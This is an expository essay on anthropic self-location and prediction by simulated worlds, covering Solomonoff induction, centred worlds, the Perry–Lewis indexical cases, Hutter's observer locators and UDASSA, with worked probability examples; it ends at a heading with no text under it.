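# Anthropic Self-Location and What Observation and Simulation Add to a Predictor's Knowledge

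## How a predictor uses simulated worlds

Self-location is the problem of working out who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. Someone who wakes in a hospital bed may know a lot of geography and history but not what day it is. Philosophers call the missing information self-locating, indexical or *de se*. They call reasoning "anthropic" when it takes into account that every observation needs an observer.

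The problem matters for the theory of prediction because one natural way to forecast is to simulate whole worlds, look for one's own situation in them, and see what happens next. Here, a predictor is any reasoner, ideal or limited, that assigns probabilities to its next observation given its past ones. Its record is the whole sequence of its observations so far.

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated induction as extrapolating one very long sequence of symbols that contains all the information the reasoner has. He thought almost every problem of induction would fit this form. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had taken a similar approach in 1950. According to Solomonoff's *Notes on Scientific Method*, Carnap represented each possible universe by a string of symbols, assigned a probability to every string, and used those to compute the probabilities of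 continuations. With two symbols and strings of length five, there are 32 such universes. After a predictor has seen 0110, only 01100 and 01101 remain possible, and its forecast depends entirely on the relative probabilities it assigned to them.

### Four steps

Carnap thought that this scheme did not strictly need scientific laws, but simulation uses them. Instead of a bare list of strings, the predictor works with world programs, each of which generates a complete candidate world from laws and initial conditions. The procedure is as follows.

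1. List the candidate worlds, and give each a weight for how plausible it is before any observation comes in.
2. Run each world program and note what the observers in that world observe.
3. Discard every world in which the predictor's record never occurs.
4. In the worlds that remain, find the record, read the observation that comes after it, and add up the weights behind each possible next observation.

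Statisticians use the first three steps on a smaller scale, to find out which settings of a model could have produced their data. The overview *Approximate Bayesian Computation* traces the idea to a thought experiment that Donald Rubin described in 1984. In *Fundamentals and Recent Developments in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Lintusaari, Gutmann and colleagues (2016) apply it to tuberculosis. Their simulator starts with one infectious person, generates infections and mutations at random, and counts how many people carry each strain. The data consisted of 20 infected people: six shared one strain, three shared another, two further strains had two people each, and seven people each had a strain to themselves. Lintusaari and colleagues simulated 20 million outbreaks, each time drawing the unknown transmission rate from a range of possible values, and kept a rate only if its outbreak reproduced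 the data exactly. About 40,000 outbreaks, or 0.2 per cent, did so. The distribution of the rates they kept agreed very closely with the correct answer, which they could also calculate directly in this simple case.

The example also suggests how much computation this method can take. When the data are rich, often almost no runs match them exactly, so statisticians accept near misses and an approximate answer. Exact matches would be far rarer for a predictor with a lifetime of observations in its record. An ideal predictor has no limits on computation, but it still faces the difficulties of self-location.

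### Prior, likelihood and Bayes's rule

The weight in step 1 is the *prior* probability of a world. The *likelihood* of a world is the probability that the record would come out as it did if that world were the real one. Bayes's rule combines the two into a *posterior* probability, the weight that the world deserves once the record is in. For a world *H* and a record *x*, it reads

$$P(H \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(x \mid H')\,P(H')}$$

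The sum below the line runs over all the candidate worlds, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

In a deterministic world, the likelihood is either 1 or 0. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains this with an ordered deck of cards, which either does or does not begin with the cards one has turned over. Multiplying by 0 removes a world and multiplying by 1 leaves it unchanged, which is all that step 3 does. If a fair coin settles each symbol, the likelihood of 0110 is 1/16, and about one run in sixteen will match. Lintusaari and colleagues accordingly describe the test for a match as an implementation of conditioning, the operation that Bayes's rule expresses.

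The forecast in step 4 is the average of the surviving worlds' predictions, weighted by each world's posterior. It can be uncertain even if every candidate world is deterministic. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of two doors, one with a cat behind it and one with a dog. Nothing about the doors is random, but someone who is 60 per cent confident that the cat is behind the first door should forecast a cat there with probability 0.6.

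If two worlds both give likelihood 1 to everything the predictor has seen, Bayes's rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. A world with twice the prior of the other also has twice the posterior, however long the record. When two such worlds differ on the next symbol, the forecast therefore depends only on the prior.

### Program length and the universal distribution

The result of giving all the candidates equal probability depends on how one describes them, so two reasoners who could both claim to be neutral can disagree. Rathmanner and Hutter consider 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls. A reasoner who treats every possible number of black balls as equally likely spreads its belief evenly over the proportion of black balls in the urn, while one who treats every possible sequence of draws as equally likely is nearly certain that the proportion is close to half,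 because vastly more sequences have about 500 black balls than have 10 or 990.

An influential alternative sets the weights by program length. Each world program is a string of 0s and 1s, and a program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. Simple worlds, meaning those with short programs, therefore start with more weight. For the weights to behave as probabilities, their sum must be at most one. Bédard (2025) proves in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that this holds as long as no program is the beginning of another, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

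One of Bédard's examples of such a set is 0, 10, 110 and 111. Suppose that these were the only programs there are, and that each printed a single stream of observations (the outputs here are invented):

| Program | Weight | Output begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 01101 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 01011 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 01100 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 11111 |

A predictor with the record 0110 discards the second and fourth programs. The remaining weights, 1/2 and 1/8, add up to 5/8. Dividing by that total gives the first program a posterior of 4/5 and the third a posterior of 1/5, so the predictor expects a 1 with probability 4/5.

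The *universal distribution* does the same with every program that a general-purpose computer can run. The probability of a record *x* is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. The asterisk means that anything may follow *x*, and the sum includes only minimal programs, which stop producing *x* if one cuts bits off their end. Rathmanner and Hutter interpret M(x) as the probability that the machine prints *x* when each bit of its input is chosen by tossing a fair coin. A short program is more probable only because fewer tosses have to match it.

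In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff dates his discovery of this distribution to 1960. After a string x, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), and predicting by this rule is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can compute M exactly. It can approximate M ever more closely, as it can the square root of 2, but for M there is never a useful bound on the remaining error.

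Program length also depends on the machine, since a world that takes ten pages to specify in one programming language may take two in another. Solomonoff does not consider this a defect, because he thinks a predictor needs prior information to solve any problem, and the choice of machine supplies it.

In the long run the choice does little harm. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the case in which a deterministic program generates the stream. The probability that the predictor places on wrong symbols at each step, summed over the endless stream, is at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the prior weight of the true program. Because this total is finite, the errors must eventually die away. But for a true program of 1,000 bits the bound is about 693, which allows a lot of error for a predictor with a short record.

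### Worlds A and B

The programs discussed so far print the observer's record itself, starting from the first symbol, whereas a world program prints a whole world. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, asks the reader to picture this output as a huge data file, a high-resolution film of the universe from beginning to end. The observer's experience is a much smaller string of bits somewhere within that file, like the footage from a moving robot's camera. Extracting the record from the world therefore also requires a locator, a set of instructions that picks out one stream of observations and has its own length in bits.

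A run of a simulated world gives one record for each observer in it, and several of these records may be the same. The tuberculosis simulator did not have this problem, because each run gave one set of data, which either matched or did not. A *matching place* is a position in a world where the predictor's exact record occurs.

Suppose the record is 0110 and there are two candidate worlds, A and B, both deterministic and each with a prior of 1/2. World A has two observers, one of whom has the record 0110 and sees a 1 next. World B has twelve observers, three of whom have the record 0110. Of those three, one sees a 1 next and two see a 0.

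| World | Prior | Observers | Matching places | Next observation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 12 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 |

The predictor runs both programs and discards neither world, since the record occurs in each. In A it reads off a 1. In B it reads off a 1 and two 0s, and the procedure can't continue because the predictor has assigned weights to worlds but not to places within them. It could treat the three places alike and assign a probability of 1/3 to a 1 in B. That may well be sensible, but it adds to the four steps, and the urn example shows that treating cases alike can involve substantial assumptions that are easy to miss.

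The problem begins earlier, in step 3. Bayes's rule needs the probability of the record given the world, which can mean two things for B. It can mean the probability that 0110 occurs *somewhere* in B, which is 1. It can also mean the probability that 0110 is *this* predictor's record, which depends on which of the twelve observers the predictor might have been, and the program for B doesn't specify this. On the first reading, A and B both have likelihood 1 and stay at 1/2 each. But B has three matching places and A has one, so someone might argue that B should count three times as much, which would put A at 1/4 and B at 3/4.

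A predictor that treats the three places in B alike gives a 1 a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 if it keeps the two worlds equally likely, and 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 if it counts every match equally. Both figures come from the same record, priors and completed simulations, and philosophers who have proposed rules for weighing matches disagree about which figure is right in such cases.

So the predictor must first work out which of the four matching places is its own or, if it can't, how to divide its belief among them. Hutter illustrates this with an extreme case, a universe in which every finite pattern occurs somewhere. A short program can describe that universe perfectly, but the description is useless to anyone who doesn't know where they are in it.

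A second question is whether the predictor learns anything from running the programs that its record did not already contain. Before step 2, it had its record, its priors and the text of two programs, and that text already determined everything that happens in A and B, including the two observers who see a 0. Bédard proves the data processing inequality, which states that the result of any computation on some data carries no more information about the world than the data did. This theorem seems to apply to the output of a simulation. But a predictor that has read the program for B and not yet run it may have no idea that the record occurs there three times, or even once. Its forecast may therefore be different an hour later, after the run, even though its record has gained no symbols from the outside world.

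## What a complete simulation leaves undetermined

Even if the predictor has finished its simulations and knows everything that happens in worlds A and B, it doesn't know which of the four matching places is its own. Philosophers have examined this kind of ignorance mainly through stories about people who know a great deal about the world but lack a belief they need in order to act.

### The shopper, the amnesiac and the two gods

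In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them they were making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until Perry realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

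Perry argues that he can explain why he stopped only by using the word "I". Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have led him to look in his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and he needs "I" again to state that belief. Words like "I", "here" and "now" are *indexicals*, which means that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls an indexical essential when an explanation of what someone did fails without it. In another of his examples, a professor believes all along that the department meeting starts at noon, but gets up from his desk only when he comes to believe that it starts now. Perry also imagines two lost campers who accept every sentence in the same guidebook but disagree about where they are.

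A finished simulation provides a very detailed description of the world it simulates. Perry (1977), in *Frege on Demonstratives*, considered how much a reader could learn from such a description. In his example, Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. According to Perry, however much Lingens reads, he won't know who or where he is until he can think that *this* place is aisle five on floor six and that *he* is Lingens.

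Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, adds that the books can help Lingens because he can also see what is around him. If he works out from his reading that exactly one person in the world is in a perceptual situation like his, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, on floor six, he learns who and where he is. In the four steps of simulation, his perceptual situation is his record and the library supplies the world. He succeeds because only one place in that world matches his record.

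Lewis also describes a harder case, in which two gods inhabit the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may have an equally perfect view of the whole world, so that they can't tell where they are looking from. A god who found out that he lived on the tallest mountain would know more than before, but he wouldn't have learned anything new about what the world is like.

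Such gods may not be possible, because a god who throws thunderbolts might be expected to notice that he does. World B doesn't raise this doubt, because three of its observers have had exactly the same observations. A predictor with that record cannot tell from it which of them it is.

### Centred worlds

Representing what the gods don't know requires possibilities that are finer than whole worlds. A *centred world* is a possible world together with a marked individual and time. Lewis found a version of the idea in the work of W. V. Quine, who considered a cat trying to get onto a roof to escape a dog. Whole worlds seem too coarse to describe what the cat wants. Some possible worlds contain many similar cats, one of them on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, and such a world seems to be both what the cat wants and what he fears. Marking one of the cats solves the problem. The cat wants a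 world whose marked cat is safe on a roof and fears a world whose marked cat is in the dog's jaws, and no centred world is both.

The mark has to include a time because people can also be lost in time. Lewis's example is an insomniac who knows that he lies awake all through the night of 13–14 February 1978 but at 3.49 a.m. still wonders what time it is.

*Stalnaker on Sleeping Beauty* (Weatherson 2011) writes a centred world as a triple, ⟨world, agent, time⟩. The content of a belief is a set of triples, and the belief is true if ⟨your world, you, now⟩ belongs to the set. If a belief is only about what the world is like, such as the belief that a certain glue dissolves in acetone, its set contains either all of a given world's triples or none of them. The set for a self-locating belief, such as the belief that one lives on the tallest mountain, can contain only some of a world's triples. The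 gods have narrowed the possible worlds down to one, but each still has two centred worlds left, one centred on the god on the tallest mountain and one centred on the other god. Every fact about the world holds in both, so no such fact can rule out either.

Lewis says that decision theory needs very little change to accommodate this. Probabilities and values attach to centred worlds, and the probability of a whole world is the sum of the probabilities of its centred worlds. He illustrates the need for the change with a later stage of Lingens's story, when Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is at Stanford and must go downstairs to get out, and the other is in the Widener library and must go up. In a world where both go down, the outcome is good for one and bad for the other, and Lingens doesn't know which outcome would be his. Knowing the value of that world as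 a whole therefore isn't enough for him to decide whether to go down.

Worlds A and B have fourteen observers between them, so after four symbols there are fourteen centred worlds. The record 0110 rules out ten of them. The remaining four are A1 and B1, where the observer sees a 1 next, and B2 and B3, where the observer sees a 0.

### Is it really ignorance about the world?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) sets out the argument from the two gods. Each god believes every true proposition about the world but is still ignorant of something, so not all beliefs can be beliefs in propositions about the world.

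Robert Stalnaker, in his 2008 book *Our Knowledge of the Internal World*, rejects the claim that the gods know everything about their world. In Schwarz's reconstruction of the view in *Stalnaker on self-location*, every individual has a *haecceity*, a property of being that very individual, independent of all its other qualities. Two possible worlds, W and V, are therefore exactly alike in their qualities, but the gods have swapped places. One god lives on the tallest mountain in W and on the coldest in V, and he doesn't know which world is real. On this account, someone who doesn't know where they are is always ignorant of something about the world.

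Weatherson sees an advantage in Stalnaker's approach, because people are uncertain about the locations of others as well as their own. Someone who sees a kiss may wonder who the two people are and when it is happening. Stalnaker can represent all these doubts in the same way, whereas Lewis's centres mark only the thinker. Stalnaker also wants a simple account of communication. If someone tells you "I was born in New Jersey" and you believe them, you should end up with the belief they expressed.

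Lewis had anticipated this kind of analysis and thought it failed, because even if V exists and the god knows that his world is W, W still contains two mountains, and for all he knows he could be living on either. Stalnaker avoids this objection by assuming that thinkers can't be in doubt about their own haecceity, so a god who learns that the world is W thereby knows where he is.

Schwarz's main objection concerns other people's haecceities. If people know only their own, the simple account of communication fails, since you can't share the speaker's belief about New Jersey without knowing the speaker's haecceity. But if people know the haecceity of anything they can think about, they end up with contradictory beliefs. Someone may think that the inventor of the zip was Hungarian and that the American who filed US patent 504,038 was not. These are the same man, so whoever thinks this would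 believe of one haecceity both that its bearer was Hungarian and that he wasn't. Schwarz finds no position between these extremes that avoids both problems.

The predictor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because running the world program doesn't reveal which observer is the predictor, whether one calls that information a location or a further fact about the world. On Stalnaker's account, world B becomes at least three worlds with the same laws and events, which differ only in which observer is the predictor. A single program generates the laws and events of all three, and its length gives no reason to prefer one over another.

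Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a more sweeping objection in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), arguing that the entire topic is an illusion. Sceptics of this kind regard Perry's cases as instances of Frege's puzzle, a more general problem about thinking of one thing in two ways. In an example Perry himself gives without indexicals, Jimmy Carter might believe that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia but not that it is the capital of the largest state east of the Mississippi, although these are the same state. Perhaps the shopper similarly had a belief about one man under the description "the shopper with the torn sack" but not under another. If so, the fact that nothing else can replace "I" in the explanation doesn't show that there is a special kind of belief.

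This challenge to the supermarket story is reasonable, but it has less force against the two gods. Torre and Weber reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information alone can resolve a Frege puzzle but not a puzzle about self-location. Carter only has to learn that Georgia is the largest state east of the Mississippi, whereas the gods have no objective information left to learn. Perry maintained in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally meant. Even someone who thinks "I" is an ordinary word still has to say what a predictor in world B should forecast when three observers share its record but don't all see the same thing next.

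### One world or several

A person can be unsure where they are simply because they are unsure what the world is like. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) calls this kind of uncertainty *superficial*, meaning that each of the centred worlds in question belongs to a different possible world. Uncertainty about one's location is *pure* when the centred worlds all belong to the same possible world.

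Her example of superficial uncertainty is waking up without an alarm and wondering what time it is. In any possible world she wakes at exactly one time that morning, so each candidate time belongs to a different world. The question amounts to how long a certain human being slept. Someone else could ask it about her, and facts about sleep would help answer it.

She illustrates pure uncertainty with Adam Elga's story of Dr Evil, who receives a credible message that someone has made a duplicate of him with exactly the same experiences. He no longer knows whether he is Dr Evil or the duplicate. Both exist in the same world, and no physical process put him in one body rather than the other, so information about how such a process works can't help him.

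A small change can turn pure uncertainty into uncertainty about the world. In another of Adlam's examples, a laboratory makes two copies of a person, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Until the copies see their hair, their uncertainty about its color is pure. Now suppose exactly one of the dyes makes the eyes sting, and neither copy knows which. For the copy with sore eyes, whether its hair is blue depends on whether the blue dye stings, which is a question about the world. Adlam concludes that pure uncertainty requires observers with exactly the same experience, which is also the condition that defines a set of matching places.

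The choice between A1 and B1 is superficial, and the choice among B1, B2 and B3 is pure. Together, the four places form a mixed case, like the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss she hasn't seen. Adlam thinks that everyday uncertainty about location is nearly always superficial, and that people's intuitions come from those cases. She also argues that no way of assigning probabilities in pure cases is rationally compelling. Even someone who disagrees with her has to accept a limit on what further observation can do.

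### Why the odds do not move

Bayes's rule leaves the odds between two worlds unchanged when both are certain to produce the record, and the same is true of two places. Let *c* and *d* be two centred worlds, and let *x* be the record so far. Dividing one posterior by the other cancels the sum below the line:

$$\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(d \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid d)} \times \frac{P(c)}{P(d)}$$

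If observers at *c* and *d* are both certain to have the record *x*, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If the two streams of observations agree for 999 symbols and differ at the thousandth, the odds stay the same for 999 steps, and then the thousandth symbol rules out one of the places. If the streams agree forever, the odds never change. In worlds with chance events, the odds also stay the same whenever the record is equally probable at both places, because the likelihoods cancel.

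Suppose the predictor with the record 0110 now sees a 0. The table shows three sets of starting weights before and after the new symbol. The first set makes worlds A and B equally likely and divides B's half equally among the places in B. The second gives every match equal weight. The third also makes the worlds equally likely but favours B2 over the other places in B.

| Place | Next symbol | Equal worlds, equal shares | Every match equal | Equal worlds, unequal shares |
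|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1/2 → 0 | 1/4 → 0 | 1/2 → 0 |
| B1 | 1 | 1/6 → 0 | 1/4 → 0 | 1/10 → 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 1/6 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/2 | 3/10 → 3/4 |
| B3 | 0 | 1/6 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/2 | 1/10 → 1/4 |

The observation rules out A1, so the predictor is certain that it is in B. It also rules out B1. But the odds between B2 and B3 stay at 1 to 1 for the first two sets of weights and 3 to 1 for the third. A predictor that began by favouring B2 three to one will get no evidence against those odds as long as the two streams agree.

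If the next symbol had been a 1, A1 and B1 would have remained, and the odds in favour of A would be 3 to 1, 1 to 1 or 5 to 1, depending on the starting weights. This uncertainty is superficial, and the odds still come from the prior. A prior over worlds, such as one based on program length, can help the predictor choose between A and B, but it needs a prior over places to choose between B2 and B3.

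The derivation assumes that a place is a whole stream of observations, not a moment. Schwarz, in *Lewis on updating and self-location*, cites a 1996 footnote in which Lewis describes turning out the light just before midnight. During a long sleepless night, he gradually shifts his belief from "it is now before midnight" to "it is now after midnight", and he doubts that this change follows Bayes's rule. The change is a problem for the rule because "it is now before midnight" starts out true and becomes false. The truth of "my stream is the one at B2" doesn't change, so the predictor can apply the rule to it at every step.

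### How many observations single out a place

Observation can't separate places while their records agree, but in many worlds they don't agree for long. Suppose that a world contains the predictor's place and *N* others, and that the symbols at those other places are independent random bits. Each of them has a 1/2 chance of matching the predictor's first symbol, a 1/4 chance of matching the first two, and so on. After *n* symbols, the expected number of accidental matches is

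$$N \times 2^{-n}$$

For 10^22 other places, this number falls to about one when *n* is 73, and ten more bits bring it down to about a thousandth. A computer needs roughly 73 bits to store nine characters of plain text. The number of bits needed grows slowly with the size of the world, since doubling the number of places adds only one bit. A world with 10^44 other places would need about 146 bits.

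So a predictor that has simulated such a world can usually use even a modest record to find itself there, much as Lingens does when he works out that only one person could be seeing what he sees. But this depends on the records being independent, and observers who live under the same laws see many of the same things. If each symbol at another place has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with the predictor's, the expected number of matches among *N* places after *n* symbols is *N* × 0.9^*n*. With 10^22 places, it takes about 481 symbols to reduce that number to one. If agreement is certain, as it is for an exact duplicate with the same experiences from then on, no number of symbols can tell the two places apart.

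In an infinite world of independent random bits, no finite record is enough to determine the predictor's location. The probability that none of the first *N* other places matches a record of *n* bits is (1 − 2^(−*n*))^*N*, which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. With infinitely many places, there are certain to be infinitely many matches, on average one in every 2^*n* places. Each new symbol eliminates about half the matches in any large region, but infinitely many always remain in the whole world. This complicates the testing of theories about very large worlds, because almost any record occurs somewhere in them. The predictor also can't give every matching place the same probability, as it could in world B, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than one.

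## Describing a place inside a world

In an infinite world, the predictor needs a way to rank the places that match its observations. One proposal is to treat the description of a place as part of the theory and add the description's length in bits to that of the laws.

Hutter arrives at this proposal through the history of astronomy. A small child believes it is the centre of the world and has no trouble saying where it is. The geocentric model kept humanity at the centre but made the child one person among billions. The heliocentric model then made the Earth the third of eight planets, and modern cosmology made the Sun one of a huge number of stars. Astronomers accepted the larger models because they predicted more, but each model raised a new question about why the observer is this particular person, on this planet or near this star.

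Hutter thinks this progression eventually reduces predictive power, and can reduce it to zero. One of his examples is Lee Smolin's theory that black holes give birth to new universes with different properties. If universes of every kind exist, it is no surprise that one like ours does, but nobody can work out the properties of ours without also knowing which universe they live in. Hutter therefore calls a theory of everything complete only if it includes the observer's location.

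### One program for the world and one for the observer

Hutter identifies a theory with a program *q*. Running it on a universal Turing machine *U* produces the whole history of a universe as a string of bits, *u*. A second program, *s*, takes that string as input and extracts the observations of one observer, *o*:

$$U(q) = u, \qquad U(s, u) = o$$

*q* is a world program and *s* is a locator. The locator has to specify where the observer is, which way it is facing and what it can perceive. Hutter uses a camera as the observer to avoid arguments about human minds, and checking a theory against the camera's footage only requires comparing two files.

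Among all the pairs whose output begins with the record *x*, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length:

$$(q^*, s^*) = \arg\min_{q,\,s}\ \{\,\ell(q) + \ell(s) \;:\; U(s, U(q)) = x*\,\}$$

To make a forecast, the predictor lets this pair run past the end of the record and reads off what comes next.

The rule can favour a theory with a longer locator. Hutter uses all the astronomical tables available in 1600 as the record. The geocentric model describes the sky more or less as people on Earth see it, so its locator is simple. The heliocentric model needs a locator that converts positions relative to the Sun into positions in the Earth's sky. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the rule would favour the heliocentric one only if its world program were shorter by more than the length this conversion adds. Neither fits perfectly, so Hutter also adds the length of a table of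 corrections for everything a model gets wrong. The geocentric model needs more corrections, and in his view this makes the heliocentric model clearly superior.

Hutter makes a similar addition for chance events. If a pair gives the record a probability *P(x)* of less than one, he adds |log₂ *P(x)*| bits, the length of a code that fills in whatever the theory leaves to chance. A theory that the record came from fair coin tosses therefore gets one extra bit per symbol. The binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a program that computes them gets no extra bits, so with enough digits its total length is shorter than the coin theory's.

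### How many bits it takes to find a person

Hutter estimates the length of a locator by ordering things and numbering them. For example, one could sort all the stars that have ever existed by date of creation and give the Sun's number in that list. He puts the number of stars at about 3 × 10^22, and picking one item out of *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits.

| What the locator picks out | Out of how many | Bits |
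|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 3 × 10^22 stars | 75 |
| The Earth | 8 planets | 3 |
| One person | 7 billion people | 33 |
| Total | | 111 |

Hutter guesses that a naive program for known physics (the standard model of particle physics plus gravity) would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, which is 160,000 bits. He conjectures that the shortest possible program might be only a tenth as long, but even then the 111 bits for the location would add less than 1 per cent. He therefore accepts theories in which people occupy an unremarkable place in an enormous universe, because specifying the location adds very little to their length and they gain a great deal of predictive power.

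These figures are rough, and Hutter presents the length of the physics program as a rule-of-thumb guess. Alternatively, he mentions giving the observer's coordinates in space and time, which he says would take more bits but still very few. In a region 10^27 metres across, each of the three spatial coordinates takes about 90 bits to the nearest metre, and the time since the Big Bang takes about 59 bits to the nearest second. Together they take roughly 330 bits, still a small fraction of the total.

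The 111 bits leave out the procedures for interpreting the simulation's output, which could matter more. A simulation of particle physics doesn't label its stars or people, so a locator that uses Hutter's lists also needs a procedure for recognising a star, a planet and a person. The coordinates avoid this problem, but they only lead to a cubic metre of matter, and the locator must still specify how to get from there to what someone in it is seeing. Hutter's *s* is supposed to contain all this, but he sets perception aside when he counts the bits.

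### A universe that contains every record

One version of Hutter's universe that contains every finite pattern is a simple string of digits. Write the natural numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and join them together:

$$1\,10\,11\,100\,101\,110\,111\,1000\,1001\,1010\ldots$$

The decimal version is called Champernowne's number. If a string of bits can encode the whole history of our universe, the binary version contains that string, including the record of every observer who has ever lived. The program that prints the binary version is only a few lines long, far shorter than any program for physics.

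The record 0110 first occurs at position 24, where 1001 meets 1010, and the next symbol is a 1. It occurs again inside 101100, the binary form of 44, where the next symbol is a 0. To make a forecast, the predictor has to specify which occurrence it means. But even the first position, 24, takes five bits to write in binary (11000), one more than the record itself.

Longer records have the same problem. Hutter points out that specifying where our universe occurs in the string amounts to writing out our universe. A cleverer way of giving positions can't help in general, because a short locator together with the short world program would make a short program for the record, and most records don't have one. There are fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so they can print fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^*n* possible records of length *n*. Every record occurs somewhere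 in the Champernowne universe, so finding a match there is no achievement, and the locator has to supply the information that a theory was supposed to supply.

Hutter's rule compares the Champernowne universe with a lawful one by total description length. For a record of *n* bits, the Champernowne pair usually takes about *n* bits. The lawful pair takes up to 160,000 bits for physics, plus the bits for a locator and for any parts of the record that are due to chance. The Champernowne pair can be shorter if the record is very short. The lawful pair is shorter for a record of many gigabytes with a lot of regularity, because the laws save far more bits than it takes to state them.

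A universe that runs every possible program ranks between these two. Hutter, following Jürgen Schmidhuber, calls this the universal theory of everything. Its program is also short, but a locator has to include the program for our universe in order to find it. The total length is therefore that of ordinary physics plus a small constant, which makes this theory slightly worse than the best conventional one.

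### Adding up all the pairs

Hutter's rule keeps only the shortest pair. A related proposal called UDASSA keeps them all. The letters stand for the universal distribution and the absolute self-selection assumption. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, came up with it on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and later rejected it. Hal Finney wrote brief summaries of it, and Paul Christiano discussed it in blog posts. It gives every pair a weight that halves with each additional bit, and the probability of a record is the total weight of all the pairs that reproduce it:

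$$P(x) = \sum_{(q,\,s)\,:\,U(s,\,U(q)) = x*} 2^{-\ell(q)-\ell(s)}$$

The two rules can give different forecasts. Suppose only four pairs reproduce the record 0110. One is 15 bits long and continues with a 1, while the other three are each 16 bits long and continue with a 0. Hutter's rule selects the 15-bit pair and forecasts a 1. Under UDASSA, that pair has twice the weight of each of the others, so the probability of a 0 is 3/5.

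Hutter acknowledges that many programs only slightly longer than the shortest one may make completely different predictions. He says this seldom matters in practice but can in theory. His remedy is also to keep every consistent theory and weight it by its length.

Hutter also gives an argument for these weights that doesn't assume a preference for simplicity. Suppose that all programs of up to *L* bits are equally likely. Adding bits that the machine never reads to the end of a program doesn't change its output, so a program of *l* bits has about 2^(*L*−*l*) versions, and a program one bit shorter has about twice as many. The proof covers only observers who see their entire universe and so need no locator. Extending it to people requires the further assumption that the observer's program is random too, and someone could accept that laws come from random programs without accepting that places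 do.

Finney applied UDASSA to brief moments of experience instead of whole lives, and combined it with the view that only information exists. The formula requires neither idea, only the assumptions that some computation produces the record and that shorter computations deserve more weight.

### Whether programs come in two parts

The sum over pairs relies on two assumptions that people who discuss UDASSA call "world and claw". The claw is the procedure that picks out someone's observations from a simulated world. The first assumption is that the shortest programs for a record simulate a world and extract the record from it. The second is that such a program's text divides into separate parts for the world and the claw, so that one can keep the world fixed and compare locators by length alone.

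Physics plus a locator is plausibly shorter than a program that contains a lifetime of observations and prints them. But the sum in Solomonoff induction includes every program that prints the record, and some of them may compress it without doing anything that people would recognise as simulation.

Even if people live in an external world, the convergence theorem that Rathmanner and Hutter present doesn't show that Solomonoff induction will favor programs that simulate it. The theorem limits the total error of the predictions but doesn't guarantee anything about how the programs with the most weight produce them. If two programs print the same endless stream, one by simulating galaxies and the other by some obscure shortcut, no observation can distinguish them.

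Even if the shortest programs do simulate worlds, their text may not divide cleanly into a simulation and a locator. A locator that finds a person near a certain star has to calculate distances, and so does a simulation of gravity. A program that contains this routine once and uses it for both tasks is shorter than two separate programs. The sum ℓ(*q*) + ℓ(*s*) is therefore an upper limit on the length of the shortest combined program, apart from a small constant for joining the parts. How much sharing shortens the program depends on both the world and the place, so comparing two locators alone could rank the places wrongly.

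Christiano has said in conversation that he doesn't straightforwardly endorse the world and claw assumptions, although some readers took one of his posts to do so. He starts from a probability distribution over the observer's own state, with no separate distribution over places in worlds. Defenders of the two-part version of UDASSA therefore can't simply rely on his authority.

### The choice of machine

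A universal machine can imitate any other machine once it has read a translation program of fixed length, so the shortest programs for the same output on two universal machines differ in length by at most a constant. But a translation program could easily be thousands of bits long, while Hutter's entire locator is 111 bits. One could build a machine with a very short instruction that means "the Sun", and the 75 bits for picking it out would shrink to one or two. Another machine could do the same for a star in a distant galaxy.

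Even on a single machine, the locator's length depends on which lists it uses. Sorting stars by mass instead of age would give the Sun a different number, which might be easier or harder to describe. The figure of 75 bits is right for a typical star in a list of that size, but the first star in the list takes very few bits.

A poor choice of machine causes errors in ordinary predictions, but these shrink as observations accumulate. But when two places have streams that always agree, no observation can change the relative weight the machine gives them. This matters when locator length also determines how much probability each copy of a predictor gets.

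### Why the predictor is an observer at all

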